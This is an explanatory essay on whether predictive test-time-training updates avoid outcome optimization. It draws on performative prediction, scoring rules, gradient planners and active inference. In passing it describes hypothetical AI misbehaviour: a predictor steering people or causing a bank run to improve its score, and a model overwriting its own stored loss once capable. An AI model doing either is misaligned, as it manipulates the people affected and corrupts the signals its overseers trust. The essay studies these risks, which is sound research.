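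The verdict thus depends on which variables you put in the diagram, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) criticizes the method more sharply for relying on special variables that describe how one thing depends on another, such as the slipperiness of the ice. You can write the same causal model with or without these variables, and the method finds an agent in only one of the two versions. The label "agent" is therefore not much use for judging premise 1, and it is more useful to ask which effects a system adapts to bring about. The inner loop adapts to reduce error on text that has already arrived.

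### Gradient descent on a plan

The clearest counterexample to premise 1 comes from robotics. Two characters in *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) help explain how it works. Alexei is playing a video game, which he can treat as a function, so he considers different inputs and picks the one that leads to the best result. Emmy is part of the world she wants to change. She will take only one action, and she has no function in which to try out the others. A *world model*, a neural network that predicts the next state of the world from the current state and an action, gives her an approximate one.

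Because a world model is a neural network, it has gradients, and you can take them with respect to an action as easily as with respect to a weight. Here is the update of a test-time-training layer above the update of a gradient-based planner:

new W = W − η × gradient of ‖Wk − v‖² with respect to W

new a = a − η × gradient of ‖f(z, a) − goal‖² with respect to a

In the second line, z is the current state, a is a planned action or sequence of actions, and f(z, a) is the state the world model predicts will result. Both lines describe gradient descent on a squared error, which changes only numbers in memory. But v is something the model has already received, while the goal is a state someone wants the world to be in.

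Suppose that in the earlier example, W is how many degrees a heater warms a room per notch on its dial, and k is the dial setting. The model starts with W = 0.5. Yesterday the dial was at 2 and the room warmed by 3 degrees, where the model would have predicted 1. The squared error is 4, and a gradient step with a step size of 0.1 raises W to 1.3, which is a better estimate of the heater's effect per notch.

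Now suppose instead that the room should get 3 degrees warmer, and that the planner first considers a setting of 2. The predicted warming is again 1 and the squared error is again 4. This time W stays at 0.5 and the gradient step changes k. The derivative is 2W(Wk − 3) = −2, so k rises to 2.2, and more steps take it to 6. The loss and the algorithm are the same as before, but the calculation now ends with a hand, or a motor, turning up the dial. (If the heater really gives 1.5 degrees per notch, the room will get 9 degrees warmer.)

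Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, use both kinds of update with the same network. They fit the weights of a world model to recordings of states, the actions taken in them, and the states that followed. To plan, they hold the weights fixed, start from a random sequence of five actions, and take 100 gradient steps to bring the predicted final state closer to the goal. In practice, they also reward progress toward the goal in the earlier predicted states. The system executes the first action, observes the new state and plans again. In Demski's terms, this is a controller with selection inside it, like the chess program.

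While a planner is optimizing, a planned action is only a number in memory, and it becomes an action when a motor carries it out. This is a reply to a defender who could object that the planner varies actions, which premise 1 says a test-time-training update doesn't do. Weights can also be numbers that later determine actions, as they are in reinforcement learning. Demski gives another example, in which gradients from a physics simulation are used to train a neural network to control a robot. This training selects weights for what the simulated robot achieves.

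Other planners vary different variables. *Semantic World Models* (2025) scores a sequence of actions by asking a model questions about the future, then uses gradients to adjust the actions so that the desired answers become more likely. *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* (2026) also varies the imagined states along the way, as if they could change independently of the actions. These states are internal to the planner, but varying them helps it find a plan.

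The defender might also reply that the planner optimizes a prediction, not the outcome itself. Experiments by Agrawal and colleagues partly support this. In a task where a ball has to reach a point in a maze, the world model's estimate of the distance to the goal kept shrinking during planning, but the actual distance in the simulator didn't. The planner had found actions that seemed to work only because of errors in the model. A slower method, which tries thousands of action sequences and narrows in on the best, had almost no gap between the estimated and actual distances.

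Agrawal and colleagues reduced these errors by training the world model further on slightly altered states and actions, chosen to make its predictions as wrong as possible. The planner's success rate in the maze rose from 68% to 98%, compared with 92% for the slower method. On a task with a jointed arm, it rose from 42% to 76%. The planner still optimized a prediction, but the prediction had become a good guide to what would happen. All these results come from simulators, and it isn't clear yet whether the method would work reliably on a physical robot.

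Kenton and colleagues discuss a similar mistake about recommender systems. A system scored on users' clicks may nudge people towards extreme views, because that makes their clicks easier to predict. One proposed remedy was to score the system on clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of on real clicks. But developers usually build such a model from records of past clicks. If people reacted differently to what they saw, the predicted clicks would change, and so would the recommendations. By the test in *Discovering Agents*, the system would still be influencing its users in a goal-directed way. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the people who proposed the remedy probably meant to derive the predictions in another way.

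### Three questions to ask of any optimization

Premise 1 is therefore not a sound reason to think that an update is safe by its nature, because it covers only one of three things that matter: what the process varies, what its score refers to, and whether anything acts on the result.

A process optimizes outcomes when its score refers to events that the quantity it varies can influence, and something then acts on the result. A planner whose plans were never carried out would only be calculating. These criteria identify a kind of optimization but don't measure its strength or danger, so a thermostat and a chess program can fall into the same category.

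The model acts on the test-time-training layer's result, because it computes all its later words with the new weights. Any argument for treating the layer differently from the planner must therefore depend entirely on what the layer's score refers to.

| System | What it varies | What the score refers to | Does anything act on the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least-squares solver | Coefficients of a formula | Error on data already collected | Only if someone uses the formula |
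| Test-time-training layer | Fast weights | Error on text that has already arrived | Yes, the model writes its next words with the new weights |
| Thermostat | Whether the heater is on | Gap between the room's temperature and the setting | Yes, at once |
| Chess program | Moves on an internal board | Predicted strength of the resulting position | Yes, it plays the best move it finds |
| Gradient-based planner | Planned actions, and sometimes imagined states | Predicted distance from a goal | Yes, it executes the first action and plans again |

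## The part of the derivative that a predictive update leaves out

The defence now depends on premise 2, that the update scores parameters only by their fit to data that have already arrived. No update can change those data, but a model in use influences the data it receives next. Like the chatbot that asks yes-or-no questions, it could lower its average error by making the world easier to predict. Premise 2 is reassuring only if the gradient steps don't push the model to do this, and a little calculus shows when they do.

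### Predictions that change what they predict

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in their survey *Performative Prediction*, trace the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that nobody could forecast the economy reliably, because any forecast with enough authority would change what people did and so change the economy. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in a paper also called *Performative Prediction*, brought this idea into machine learning. When a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default, it charges more interest, which makes default more likely. A prediction can also undermine itself, as when a navigation app recommends an empty road and drivers fill it.

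Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data come from a fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with D(θ), the distribution of data that results when people use a model with parameters θ. The model's expected loss is then an average over D(θ), so changing θ changes both the predictions and the data used to test them. If D(θ) is the same for every θ, the problem reduces to ordinary machine learning.

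### The two terms of the gradient

Write P(z; θ) for the probability of encountering a piece of data z, and ℓ(z; θ) for the loss on it. The expected loss is

L(θ) = sum over z of P(z; θ) × ℓ(z; θ)

Because θ appears in both factors, the product rule gives two terms:

gradient of L = sum of P × (gradient of ℓ) + sum of ℓ × (gradient of P)

The first sum, the *learning term*, measures how the loss on fixed data changes with θ. The second sum, the *steering term*, measures how θ changes the data's probabilities, with the loss on each piece of data held fixed, so following it makes high-loss data rarer. The names come from Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, who distinguish learning about current conditions from steering the data towards conditions that allow a lower loss.

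An ordinary predictive update computes the gradient of ℓ on data that have already arrived. Averaged over D(θ), this gradient equals the learning term. The steering term is missing because recorded observations are constants, so their derivative with respect to θ is zero.

To estimate the steering term, you need to find out how P depends on θ. The gradient of P equals P times the gradient of log P, which lets Hamaguchi, Hikima and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Gradient-Based Methods for a Broader Class of Optimization Problems*, rewrite the term as an average:

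steering term = average over D(θ) of ℓ × (gradient of log P)

Policy-gradient reinforcement learning uses the same formula. The system picks an output at random, with probabilities that its parameters θ control, and the world reacts. The probability P of the episode is the probability of the output times the probability of the reaction given that output. Only the first factor depends on θ, so the system can compute the gradient of log P without a model of the world. It observes the loss and makes the outputs that led to low losses more likely.

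Other methods measure the influence directly. *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model* (2021) estimates both terms, using the history of the model's earlier updates to estimate its influence. The main method of Hamaguchi and colleagues deploys versions of the model with one parameter slightly raised or lowered and compares the resulting data. This takes two extra deployments per parameter at every step, which would be 176 million deployments for the 88 million fast weights in the 760-million-parameter version of TTT-E2E. A test-time update runs no such experiments, and one can't tell from a single stretch of text how it would have differed with different weights.

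### A forecast that affects its own event

Suppose a newspaper publishes the probability p that a town's shops will run out of flour this week, and readers react by stocking up. The true chance of a shortage is

f(p) = 0.1 + 0.6p

This is 10% if the paper calls a shortage impossible and 70% if it calls one certain. The paper scores itself by squared error, which is (1 − p)² if there is a shortage and p² if there isn't. Its expected loss is

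f(1 − p)² + (1 − f)p² = f(1 − 2p) + p²

The learning term is the derivative with respect to p when f is held fixed, which is 2(p − f). The steering term comes from the change in f alone. It is the slope of f, 0.6, times the factor that multiplies f, 1 − 2p, which gives 0.6(1 − 2p). The two terms add up to 0.4(1 − p).

| Forecast p | True chance f | Expected loss | Learning term | Steering term | Full gradient |
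|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.1 | −0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.1875 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.58 | 0.292 | 0.44 | −0.36 | 0.08 |

With a step size of 0.5, steps on the learning term alone move a forecast from 0.5 to 0.4, 0.34, 0.304 and 0.282, approaching 0.25. The first step on the full gradient is the same, because the steering term is zero at 0.5. The next steps move the forecast to 0.28, 0.136 and then 0, where it stops because a probability can't be negative.

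The forecast of 0 has a lower expected loss than the accurate forecast of 0.25 (0.1 versus 0.1875), even though the true chance is then 10%. The expected loss equals f(1 − f) + (p − f)², where the first term measures how uncertain the event is and the second how inaccurate the forecast is. When the paper announces that there is no risk, the inaccuracy adds 0.01 to the loss, but the announcement also calms readers, which lowers the first term from 0.1875 to 0.09.

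A policy-gradient learner would discover this by trial and error. Suppose the paper tosses a coin each week to decide between publishing 0.2 and 0.3. The average loss is 0.172 for 0.2 and 0.202 for 0.3, so the learner shifts towards 0.2, and eventually towards 0. Dividing the 0.03 difference in loss by the 0.1 difference in forecast gives a slope of 0.3, the full gradient at 0.25. An ordinary predictive step adjusts the current forecast to fit each week's outcome, without comparing the losses from different forecasts. From 0.25, it raises the forecast after a week with a shortage and lowers it by a third as much after a week without one. Shortages come one week in four, so the changes cancel out on average.

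Premise 2 therefore holds in a stronger form than the defender needed. Although the paper's forecasts influenced the data, the update put no pressure on the paper to exploit that influence. A defender of test-time training can accept that a chatbot's words affect what people write back, as long as each update treats their replies as given.

Leaving out the steering term can also do harm. Hamaguchi and colleagues give the example of a seller who sets a profit margin m and sells 100 − 10m units, with a loss equal to minus the profit. An update that takes last week's sales as given keeps raising the margin until m = 10, where nobody buys anything. Following the full gradient leads to m = 5 and a profit of 250. Ignoring the influence can keep predictions honest when the loss measures accuracy, but the seller's loss measures profit, so ignoring the margin's effect on sales drives the profit to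 zero.

### Stable points and optimal points

Perdomo and colleagues call a model *performatively stable* if its loss on the data it produces is at least as low as any other model's loss on the same data. They call it *performatively optimal* if that loss is at least as low as any other model's loss on the data that the other model would produce. In the flour example, 0.25 is stable and 0 is optimal.

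Suppose the editor considers switching from 0.25 to 0. On current data, with shortages in a quarter of weeks, the switch would raise the loss from 0.1875 to 0.25, so a test on past weeks would count against it. Once readers react, the loss falls to 0.1. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split the effect of any such change into its effect on current data (here +0.0625) and the effect of the shift in the data (here −0.15). They compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data at a stable point never contradict the model.

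Stability is also much easier to confirm than optimality, as Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*. You can test whether a model is stable by refitting it on the data it produces and seeing whether it changes, but to confirm that it is optimal, you would have to know how the world would react to every alternative model.

Stable forecasts exist under mild conditions. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner retell an argument for this that Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon made in the 1950s. If you plot the resulting chance against the forecast, with both running from 0 to 1, any unbroken curve from the left edge to the right edge must meet the diagonal where the two are equal. Morgenstern was therefore wrong that influence makes accurate forecasting impossible in principle.

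Finding such a point by repeated refitting is another matter. Perdomo and colleagues prove that refitting converges to a unique stable point if

ε < γ/β

Here ε measures how far the data move when the parameters change by one unit, γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and β measures how quickly the gradient changes with the data. In the flour example, ε is 0.6 and both γ and β are 2, so the condition holds. Each refit leaves at most εβ/γ = 0.6 of the remaining gap, as in the sequence 0.5, 0.4, 0.34. Small gradient steps converge under the same condition, though more slowly. The theorem requires a loss that curves upwards in every direction. A deep network's loss doesn't, so the theorem is a useful guide for TTT-E2E but doesn't guarantee that it converges.

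The condition fails if the model's influence is too strong. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) considers a video platform that promotes whatever it predicts people will watch. Suppose people would watch a video for 1 minute based on its quality alone, and each predicted minute adds another 1.5 minutes of viewing. Repeated refitting then raises the prediction from 1 minute to 2.5, then to 4.75, and so on without limit. Hardt shows that a penalty on large predictions can stop this. If the penalty is the square of the prediction, the prediction settles at 2 minutes, but visitors then watch for 4. The prediction is therefore stable under the penalized loss but inaccurate. Predictions for different videos do remain proportional to their quality.

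Hardt also shows that you can calculate the strength of the influence from two rounds of refitting. In the flour sequence, the forecast changed by −0.1 and then by −0.06, a ratio of 0.6. Hardt uses this ratio to calculate the stable point directly, but you would also need it to compute the steering term. A system that recorded its own updates could work out the ratio, provided that the readers' reactions stayed the same, but an ordinary predictive step doesn't use it.

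### Why supervised learning works in one direction

The flour example has one forecast and one event, but a language model makes many predictions in a row, and an early one might make later ones easier. Demski's essay *Partial Agency* explains why supervised learning, which trains a model on questions with known answers, gives the model little reason to exploit this. When beliefs and reality don't match, we are supposed to change the beliefs. Demski describes this as optimizing "only in one direction" and finds it puzzling, because a loss measures only the mismatch, which changing reality would also reduce.

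Suppose a model could answer Monday's question in a way that makes Tuesday's much easier. Doing so would raise Monday's loss from 1 to 1.2 and lower Tuesday's from 2 to 0.5, so the total would fall by 1.3. But Monday's gradient weakens the parts of the network that produced the manipulative answer, because it raised Monday's loss. Tuesday's gradient strengthens the parts that answered the easy question well, which need not be the same ones. Demski compares these other parts to parasites, because they benefit from the manipulative answer without helping to produce it. Reinforcement learning can avoid this problem because it tracks how behaviour at one time affects rewards at another.

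Demski acknowledges a gap in the argument. If the parts that manipulate Monday's answer also exploit it on Tuesday, the gradient may reinforce them. Demski considers this fragile, because parts that only exploit the answer should gradually replace parts that do both.

Some of Demski's colleagues call the phenomenon *myopia*, since the learner considers only the current question. Others speak of *stop-gradients*, after a programming instruction to ignore one path of influence when computing a derivative. The flour example shows that myopia alone isn't enough. The false forecast improves its own score that same week, so a newspaper trying to reduce only this week's loss would still have a reason to publish it. Holding the data fixed removes the steering term from the loss, but making the loss local (premise 5) does not.

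In the comments, Wei Dai raised another objection, that training might produce a model that itself aims to minimize the number the computer stores as the loss. Such a model would give good answers while that was the easiest way to lower the number, then overwrite the stored number directly once it was capable enough. Another commenter said they would be very surprised by this, because the goal requires a detailed picture of the computer and simpler goals would work about as well during training. Demski thought this reply was probably right but wanted a theory that could account for the objection. The decomposition can't settle the question, because it describes what an update favours and not what the resulting network computes.

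### Honest scoring rules are not enough

A loss is a *proper scoring rule* if forecasters can't expect a better score by reporting something other than what they believe, assuming their forecasts don't influence the event. Squared error and the cross-entropy loss of language models are both proper. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) investigated whether this property still holds when the forecast affects the event. They call a forecast a *fixed point* if it is still accurate after it is published.

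The property does not hold in general. For every strictly proper rule, there is a world with a single fixed point in which some inaccurate forecast scores better. This is true even when a change in the forecast always shifts the true probabilities by a smaller amount. Such cases are not rare. The full gradient must be zero at the best forecast, unless that forecast is at an extreme such as 0 or 1. The learning term is already zero at a fixed point, so a fixed point away from the extremes can score best only if the steering term is also zero there, which takes a coincidence. With squared error and two outcomes, such a fixed point would have to be exactly 0.5 to score best.

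In their simulations, the distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities averaged 0.1 across 948 randomly generated worlds with five outcomes. Moving 7 percentage points from one outcome to another produces about the same distance. The worlds were simple linear ones, so the figure illustrates the problem but isn't an estimate of errors in practice.

For events with two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues found scoring rules that bring the best forecast as close to accuracy as you like, if you know a limit on how much the forecast influences the event. But under these rules, the same mistake might cost a human expert millions of dollars near one probability and a few cents near another. The researchers prove that every rule with this guarantee has the same defect. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can reduce the error below a certain level, which depends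 on how strong the influence is.

Changing the derivative works better than changing the scoring rule. In *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson apply a stop-gradient to the world's reaction to the forecast. In the flour example, this means computing the loss with the true f(p) but differentiating as if f were constant, which leaves 2(p − f). With a strictly proper scoring rule, a forecast is stable under this objective exactly when it is a fixed point. A system that trains on recorded outcomes doesn't need an explicit stop-gradient, because no gradient flows through the recorded outcome back to the forecast.

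Treutlein and Hudson see two advantages in leaving out the steering term. The forecasts reflect what the system expects, so people can rely on them, and the system doesn't choose among fixed points for a purpose of its own. Even so, they would prefer systems that predict only what they can't influence. They also warn that a search over learning algorithms could bring the steering term back if it selected algorithms by their accumulated scores, as an outer loop may do.

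Another option is to have predictors compete. Treutlein and Hudson show that a prediction market comes close to a fixed point if each trader has little weight in the market's forecast, because no trader then gains much by influencing the event. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) uses competing predictors for a related problem, in which someone asks what would happen under each possible action and then picks one. A single predictor rewarded by a proper scoring rule may mislead the person choosing, but scoring predictors against each other can remove the incentive to do so.

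### A model that trains on its own writing

In test-time training, a model can generate the data it trains on. When TTT-E2E writes a long answer, for example, it takes gradient steps on its own words. Suppose it chooses between two words, A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, then takes a step on the cross-entropy of the word it wrote. Let W be the logarithm of the odds of A over B. A step of size η raises W by 0.4η after an A and lowers it by 0.6η after a B, so the average change in W is 0.6 × 0.4η − 0.4 × 0.6η = 0.

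The learning term is zero here whatever the probabilities are, and the same holds for whole texts. Hamaguchi and colleagues use this identity to reduce the noise in their estimates. The full gradient isn't zero. A model's expected loss on its own writing is its entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the writing is, and the surest way to reduce it is to write the same thing every time. A learner that followed the steering term would therefore drift towards repetition. TTT-E2E's updates on its own text add noise but cause no such drift on average.

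This depends on the model choosing words with exactly the probabilities it computes. Developers often make chatbots choose likely words more often than those probabilities dictate. If the model always writes the more likely word, it writes A every time, and each update makes A more likely. The update still computes only the learning term, but the model's word choices have skewed the data, so the result is the same as if the update had followed the steering term.

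### Accurate forecasts that do harm

Something similar happens in test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which adapts a model to a problem without knowing the right answer. TTRL samples a group of answers from the model and rewards those that agree with the majority. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) analyses TTRL with the reward held fixed during differentiation, so the gradient leaves out how the new weights will change the majority. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40%, and the reward for an answer is the chance that another sample agrees with it. The wrong answer gets a reward of 0.6 and the right one 0.4, so the update makes the wrong answer more likely. This raises its reward further, and eventually the model always gives the wrong answer.

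In their model of a single problem, almost every run ends with whichever answer was most probable at the start, unless something keeps the answers varied. The model can also include a pull towards giving every answer equal probability. With ten possible answers, a pull weaker than 0.1 always ends in collapse onto one answer, and a pull stronger than about 0.28 always prevents it. Between those values, whether the answers collapse depends on the starting probabilities.

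Hwang and Hwang also tested a remedy, a bonus for rare answers, on the language model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with problems from the MATH-500 benchmark. The bonus prevented the collapse and kept more correct answers among the samples, but it made a single answer less likely to be right. They prove that exploration that treats all answers alike can't correct a wrong majority, because it preserves the order of the answers' probabilities.

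Accuracy itself can be harmful when a forecast concerns the world. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. If the AI announces a probability p, the true probability is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The last part is zero at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so each of these forecasts is accurate once published. The slope of f is about 1.2 at 0.6, so refitting magnifies small errors there, but at 0.1 and 0.9 the slope is below 1, so errors shrink. An AI that starts at 59% drifts down to 10%, and one that starts at 61% drifts up to 90%. Both follow only the learning term and end up perfectly calibrated, but the bank probably survives in the first case and probably fails in the second.

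Adding the steering term wouldn't protect the bank either. The expected squared error is 0.09 at both 10% and 90%, so the score doesn't favor the forecast that saves the bank. The lowest error, 0.054, comes from announcing that a run is certain, which makes one happen about 95% of the time. An AI that searched for this forecast would be causing a run to improve its score. A predictive update removes that incentive by leaving the steering term out, but the forecast can still reach 90% by accident.

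*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) defines *equilibrium selection risk* as the danger that deploying a system tips society into a worse stable state. Small details such as the launch's timing, its scale or the interface design may decide which state society reaches. The paper treats this risk as separate from the usual worries about AI systems that are too capable or have the wrong goals. The bank example supports that distinction, because the AI there is accurate and has no goal beyond accuracy.

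The danger remains even when a model has a good track record, because its forecasts may have helped produce that record. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) study models that learn from a sample of people and are then used on a whole population. In the worst case, the people in the sample behave as the model predicted while everyone else does the opposite, so the model looks most reliable just before it fails on the wider population. Their bounds on this error show a trade-off between changing a population and learning about it, which they illustrate with German data on job seekers.

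The newspaper's editor could protect the bank by making sure the AI's first estimate is low. That would be sensible, but the editor would be choosing a forecast for its effect on the world, which is outcome optimization. The learning term provides no basis for this choice, because it is zero at every accurate forecast, whether or not the bank survives.

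## Theories in which perception and action reduce the same error

According to some influential theories of the brain, people see, learn and move by reducing a single quantity, the error in their predictions. On this view, recognizing a cup and reaching for one are two ways of making predictions match the senses. This conflicts with Premise 2, which treats fitting data and changing the world as different jobs. If reducing one loss can do both, a defender of test-time training can't show that an update is harmless just by pointing out that its loss is predictive.

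### Two lists and one basket

Philosophers often explain the difference between beliefs and desires with an example from Elizabeth Anscombe's book *Intention*, retold in Thompson's (1998) encyclopedia entry of the same name. A man goes shopping with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down what is in his basket. Suppose both lists include tea, but the basket contains coffee. The shopper should put the coffee back and get tea, while the detective should cross out "tea" and write "coffee".

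Philosophers call this a difference in *direction of fit*. *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* (Yon, Heyes and Press, 2020) applies the idea to brain states that need not be conscious. Belief-like states work well when they adjust to the world, and desire-like states when the world comes to match them. Under premise 2, a test-time-training update has the detective's direction of fit. But the two lists can be identical word for word, so to tell them apart you have to see whether the list or the basket changes when they disagree.

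### One error and two ways to reduce it

The best-known theory that brings perception and action together is *active inference*, developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others. It starts from the observation that an organism can survive only in a limited range of conditions. A fish has to stay in water, for example, so it has to avoid the sensations of being on land, which are very improbable for a living fish. Friston measures this improbability by *surprise*, the negative logarithm of the probability of a sensation. (The cross-entropy loss of a language model is the same formula applied to tokens.)

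Organisms can't calculate their surprise directly, but they can reduce *free energy*, which is never lower than surprise and depends only on their sensations and their internal model of the world. Under simplifying assumptions, free energy is a sum of squared prediction errors, each weighted by its *precision*, the brain's confidence in it.

Write s for what the brain senses, μ for its estimate of the state of the world, a for an action, and F for free energy. Brown, Adams and colleagues (2013), in *Active inference, sensory attenuation and illusions*, put the rules for perception and action side by side. Without a term for how the brain expects its estimate to change over time, they are:

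change in μ = − gradient of F(s, μ) with respect to μ

change in a = − gradient of F(s, μ) with respect to a

The action a doesn't appear in F, so it can lower F only by changing s. Buckley, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *The free energy principle for action and perception*, make this explicit with the chain rule:

gradient of F with respect to a = (change in s per unit of a) × (gradient of F with respect to s)

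To compute the first factor, the brain needs a model of how its actions change its sensations. Perception doesn't need this factor. An ordinary predictive update treats s as a constant, which removes the factor just as it removes the steering term.

Suppose your elbow is at an angle of 10 degrees while your brain predicts 30 degrees. Let F be half the squared error, which is 200, and let the step size be 0.5. Perception corrects the prediction from 30 to 20, then to 15, and so on toward 10. If one unit of action turns the elbow by one degree, action moves the elbow from 10 to 20, then to 25, and so on toward 30. In both cases, F falls from 200 to 50 and then to 12.5, so you can't tell from F alone whether the prediction changed or the arm moved.

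In *Predictions not commands*, Adams, Shipp and Friston (2012) argue that people move because the motor cortex predicts what the position sensors in the muscles will signal, not because it sends the muscles commands. In their account, the spinal cord compares the prediction with the actual signal, and the mismatch makes the muscle contract, as in the knee-jerk reflex. They write that such predictions should be "fulfilled" and not "corrected".

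### A goal in the form of a belief

Buckley and colleagues built a simple simulated agent of this kind. It lives on a line with a heat source and senses a temperature of 20, but its internal model wrongly predicts that the temperature will naturally drift towards 4. At first, the agent can't move. If it gives far more weight to its senses than to its model, it estimates the temperature correctly. If it weights them equally, its estimate falls between 4 and 20. Once it can act, it moves away from the heat source until the actual temperature is 4, and its free energy falls further.

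A simplified version needs only three numbers: the temperature s, the estimate μ and the expectation g. Let

F = ½(s − μ)² + ½(μ − g)²

and start with s = 20, μ = 12 and g = 4. The outcome depends on which of the three numbers the agent can change.

| What can change | Temperature s | Estimate μ | Expectation g | Final F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate only | 20 | 12 | 4 | 64 |
| Estimate and, through action, temperature | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
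| Estimate and expectation | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| All three, at equal rates | 12 | 12 | 12 | 0 |

The loss is the same in every row. The number 4 works as a goal when the agent can act but can't revise its expectation. When the agent can only revise its expectation, it gives up 4 as a mistaken belief.

Friston and Frith (2015), in *Active inference, communication and hermeneutics*, describe the predictions sent to the muscles as a "set point" for reflexes, the engineering term for a target such as the temperature set on a thermostat. Shea (2013), in *Perception versus action*, argues that perception and action may use the same computation, but in action the brain holds a prediction fixed and changes the world to match it, so the prediction has the shopper's direction of fit. Some defenders of active inference go further and see "no essential difference" between desires and predictions (quoted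 by Yon and colleagues). Shea thinks they still have to explain why the brain responds to an error by revising some predictions but moving the body to fulfil others.

### What makes a prediction a goal

In *Action Prevents Error*, Vance (2017) calls this the *action/revision problem*. The brain can't simply act and revise its prediction at once in the same place. If the elbow moved from 10 to 30 degrees while the prediction changed from 30 to 10, the error would still be 20 degrees.

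Brown and colleagues propose that the brain gives less weight, or precision, to its sensory evidence as you start to move. The evidence that your arm is still then counts for less, so the prediction that it is moving lasts long enough for the reflexes to fulfil it. This would also help explain why you can't tickle yourself. In some experiments, people feel a force and then try to reproduce it. They press harder when they press directly on themselves than when they use a robot, which suggests that they feel their own pressing less. Brown and colleagues reproduced these results almost exactly in a simulation. When they stopped the simulated brain from reducing the weight of its sensory evidence, this illusion disappeared and the simulated brain formed false beliefs about who was causing the force. People with schizophrenia show a smaller illusion.

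Yon and colleagues object that, on this account, giving a prediction more weight, or precision, means giving less to the evidence that could revise it. A single state therefore can't represent both that your hand is by your side and that you want it on the mug. Yet people keep track of their hands while reaching, and they correct the movement if something disturbs it. Vance adds that the brain could switch between predicting the desired position and the actual one, but it is unclear how it would remember the desired position in the meantime if both predictions used the same nerve cells.

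Vance's other evidence comes from patients who have lost feedback from the position sensors in their muscles. In the elbow example, the spinal cord would normally send the muscle an error of 30 − 10 = 20. Without feedback it would send the whole prediction, 30, so the movement should go wrong. Many of these patients' movements do go wrong, but one man with no useful feedback from his hands could still perform many learned tasks quickly and accurately. Another patient, reaching with his eyes closed, was as accurate as healthy people when he moved fast, but much less accurate at slow and natural speeds.

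A supporter of active inference could reply that the patients' brains had learned to send different predictions. Vance doubts this, partly because the first man could still drive his old car but couldn't learn to drive a new one. The evidence comes from only a few patients, whose surviving skills varied a lot, so it doesn't refute active inference on its own.

In Vance's alternative, the brain sends commands to the muscles along one pathway and uses a copy of each command to predict what the movement will feel like. Carrying out the command prevents the error that would arise if the arm stayed where it was. The brain can keep revising its estimate of the arm's position without losing the goal, because a separate controller stores it. Vance still holds that everything the mind does reduces prediction error, but this version needs separate machinery for perception and action, like a robot that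 uses one program to estimate its position and another to drive its motors.

*Active inference and speech motor control* (2026) repeats the objection that one prediction can't be both a belief about where a body part, such as the tongue, is and a goal for where it should go. Krupnik (2025), however, argues in *Born to act* that the split between belief and desire is unnecessary, and explains desire as an inference from how the agent feels to confidence in particular courses of action. Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2024), in *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing*, explain desire by "first priors", predictions that take priority over others. Even if proposals like these succeed, some predictions still have to play a different role from the rest.

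### The dark room

One objection to free-energy minimization is that organisms that only want to avoid surprise should find a dark, quiet room and stay there. *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses this objection as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. Friston, as the physicist, replies that surprise depends on the organism's model as well as its sensations, so a dark room is surprising to an animal that expects a varied world.

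Suppose an animal's model gives darkness a probability of 1% and divides the rest equally among four daylight scenes. In the dark room, its surprise is −ln 0.01, or about 4.6, at every moment. Outside, where the scene keeps changing, its surprise is about 1.4. The animal therefore reduces its surprise by leaving. A cave animal that gives darkness a probability of 97% has a surprise of 0.03 in the same room, so it should stay.

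This answers the objection, but the numbers in the model now serve as preferences. Information theorist Chris Thornton worries that the theory becomes true by definition if you can choose any model you like. Friston accepts the circularity and compares it to natural selection, in which organisms exist because they are fit and count as fit because they exist. Philosopher Andy Clark finds the theory promising but perhaps too flexible, because it is compatible with so many ways of life.

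Shea answers more specifically that if part of the brain predicts a certain blood sugar level and can't revise that prediction, sitting in the dark won't remove the error, and the animal has to eat. Vance agrees that this works for blood sugar but points out that most goals are flexible. Someone reaching for a cup can change their mind halfway, so a prediction that can never change is a poor model of an ordinary intention. Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020), in *Curious Inferences*, give another reason to leave the room. An agent that reduces its expected error over the long term will explore, because what it learns will help it predict better later.

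### Actions whose results nobody predicts

In *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, Godfrey-Smith (2025) argues that these theories misunderstand what action is for. A male funnel-web spider spends almost all his life in a den, ambushing prey. Staying there minimizes surprise, but no female will come to him, so he has to leave the den to mate, and males who always avoided surprise would have no descendants. Anil Seth has replied to the dark-room problem that organisms must let some things change to keep others the same, but Godfrey-Smith points out that the spider is already stable in his den and that reproduction isn't a way of keeping things the same.

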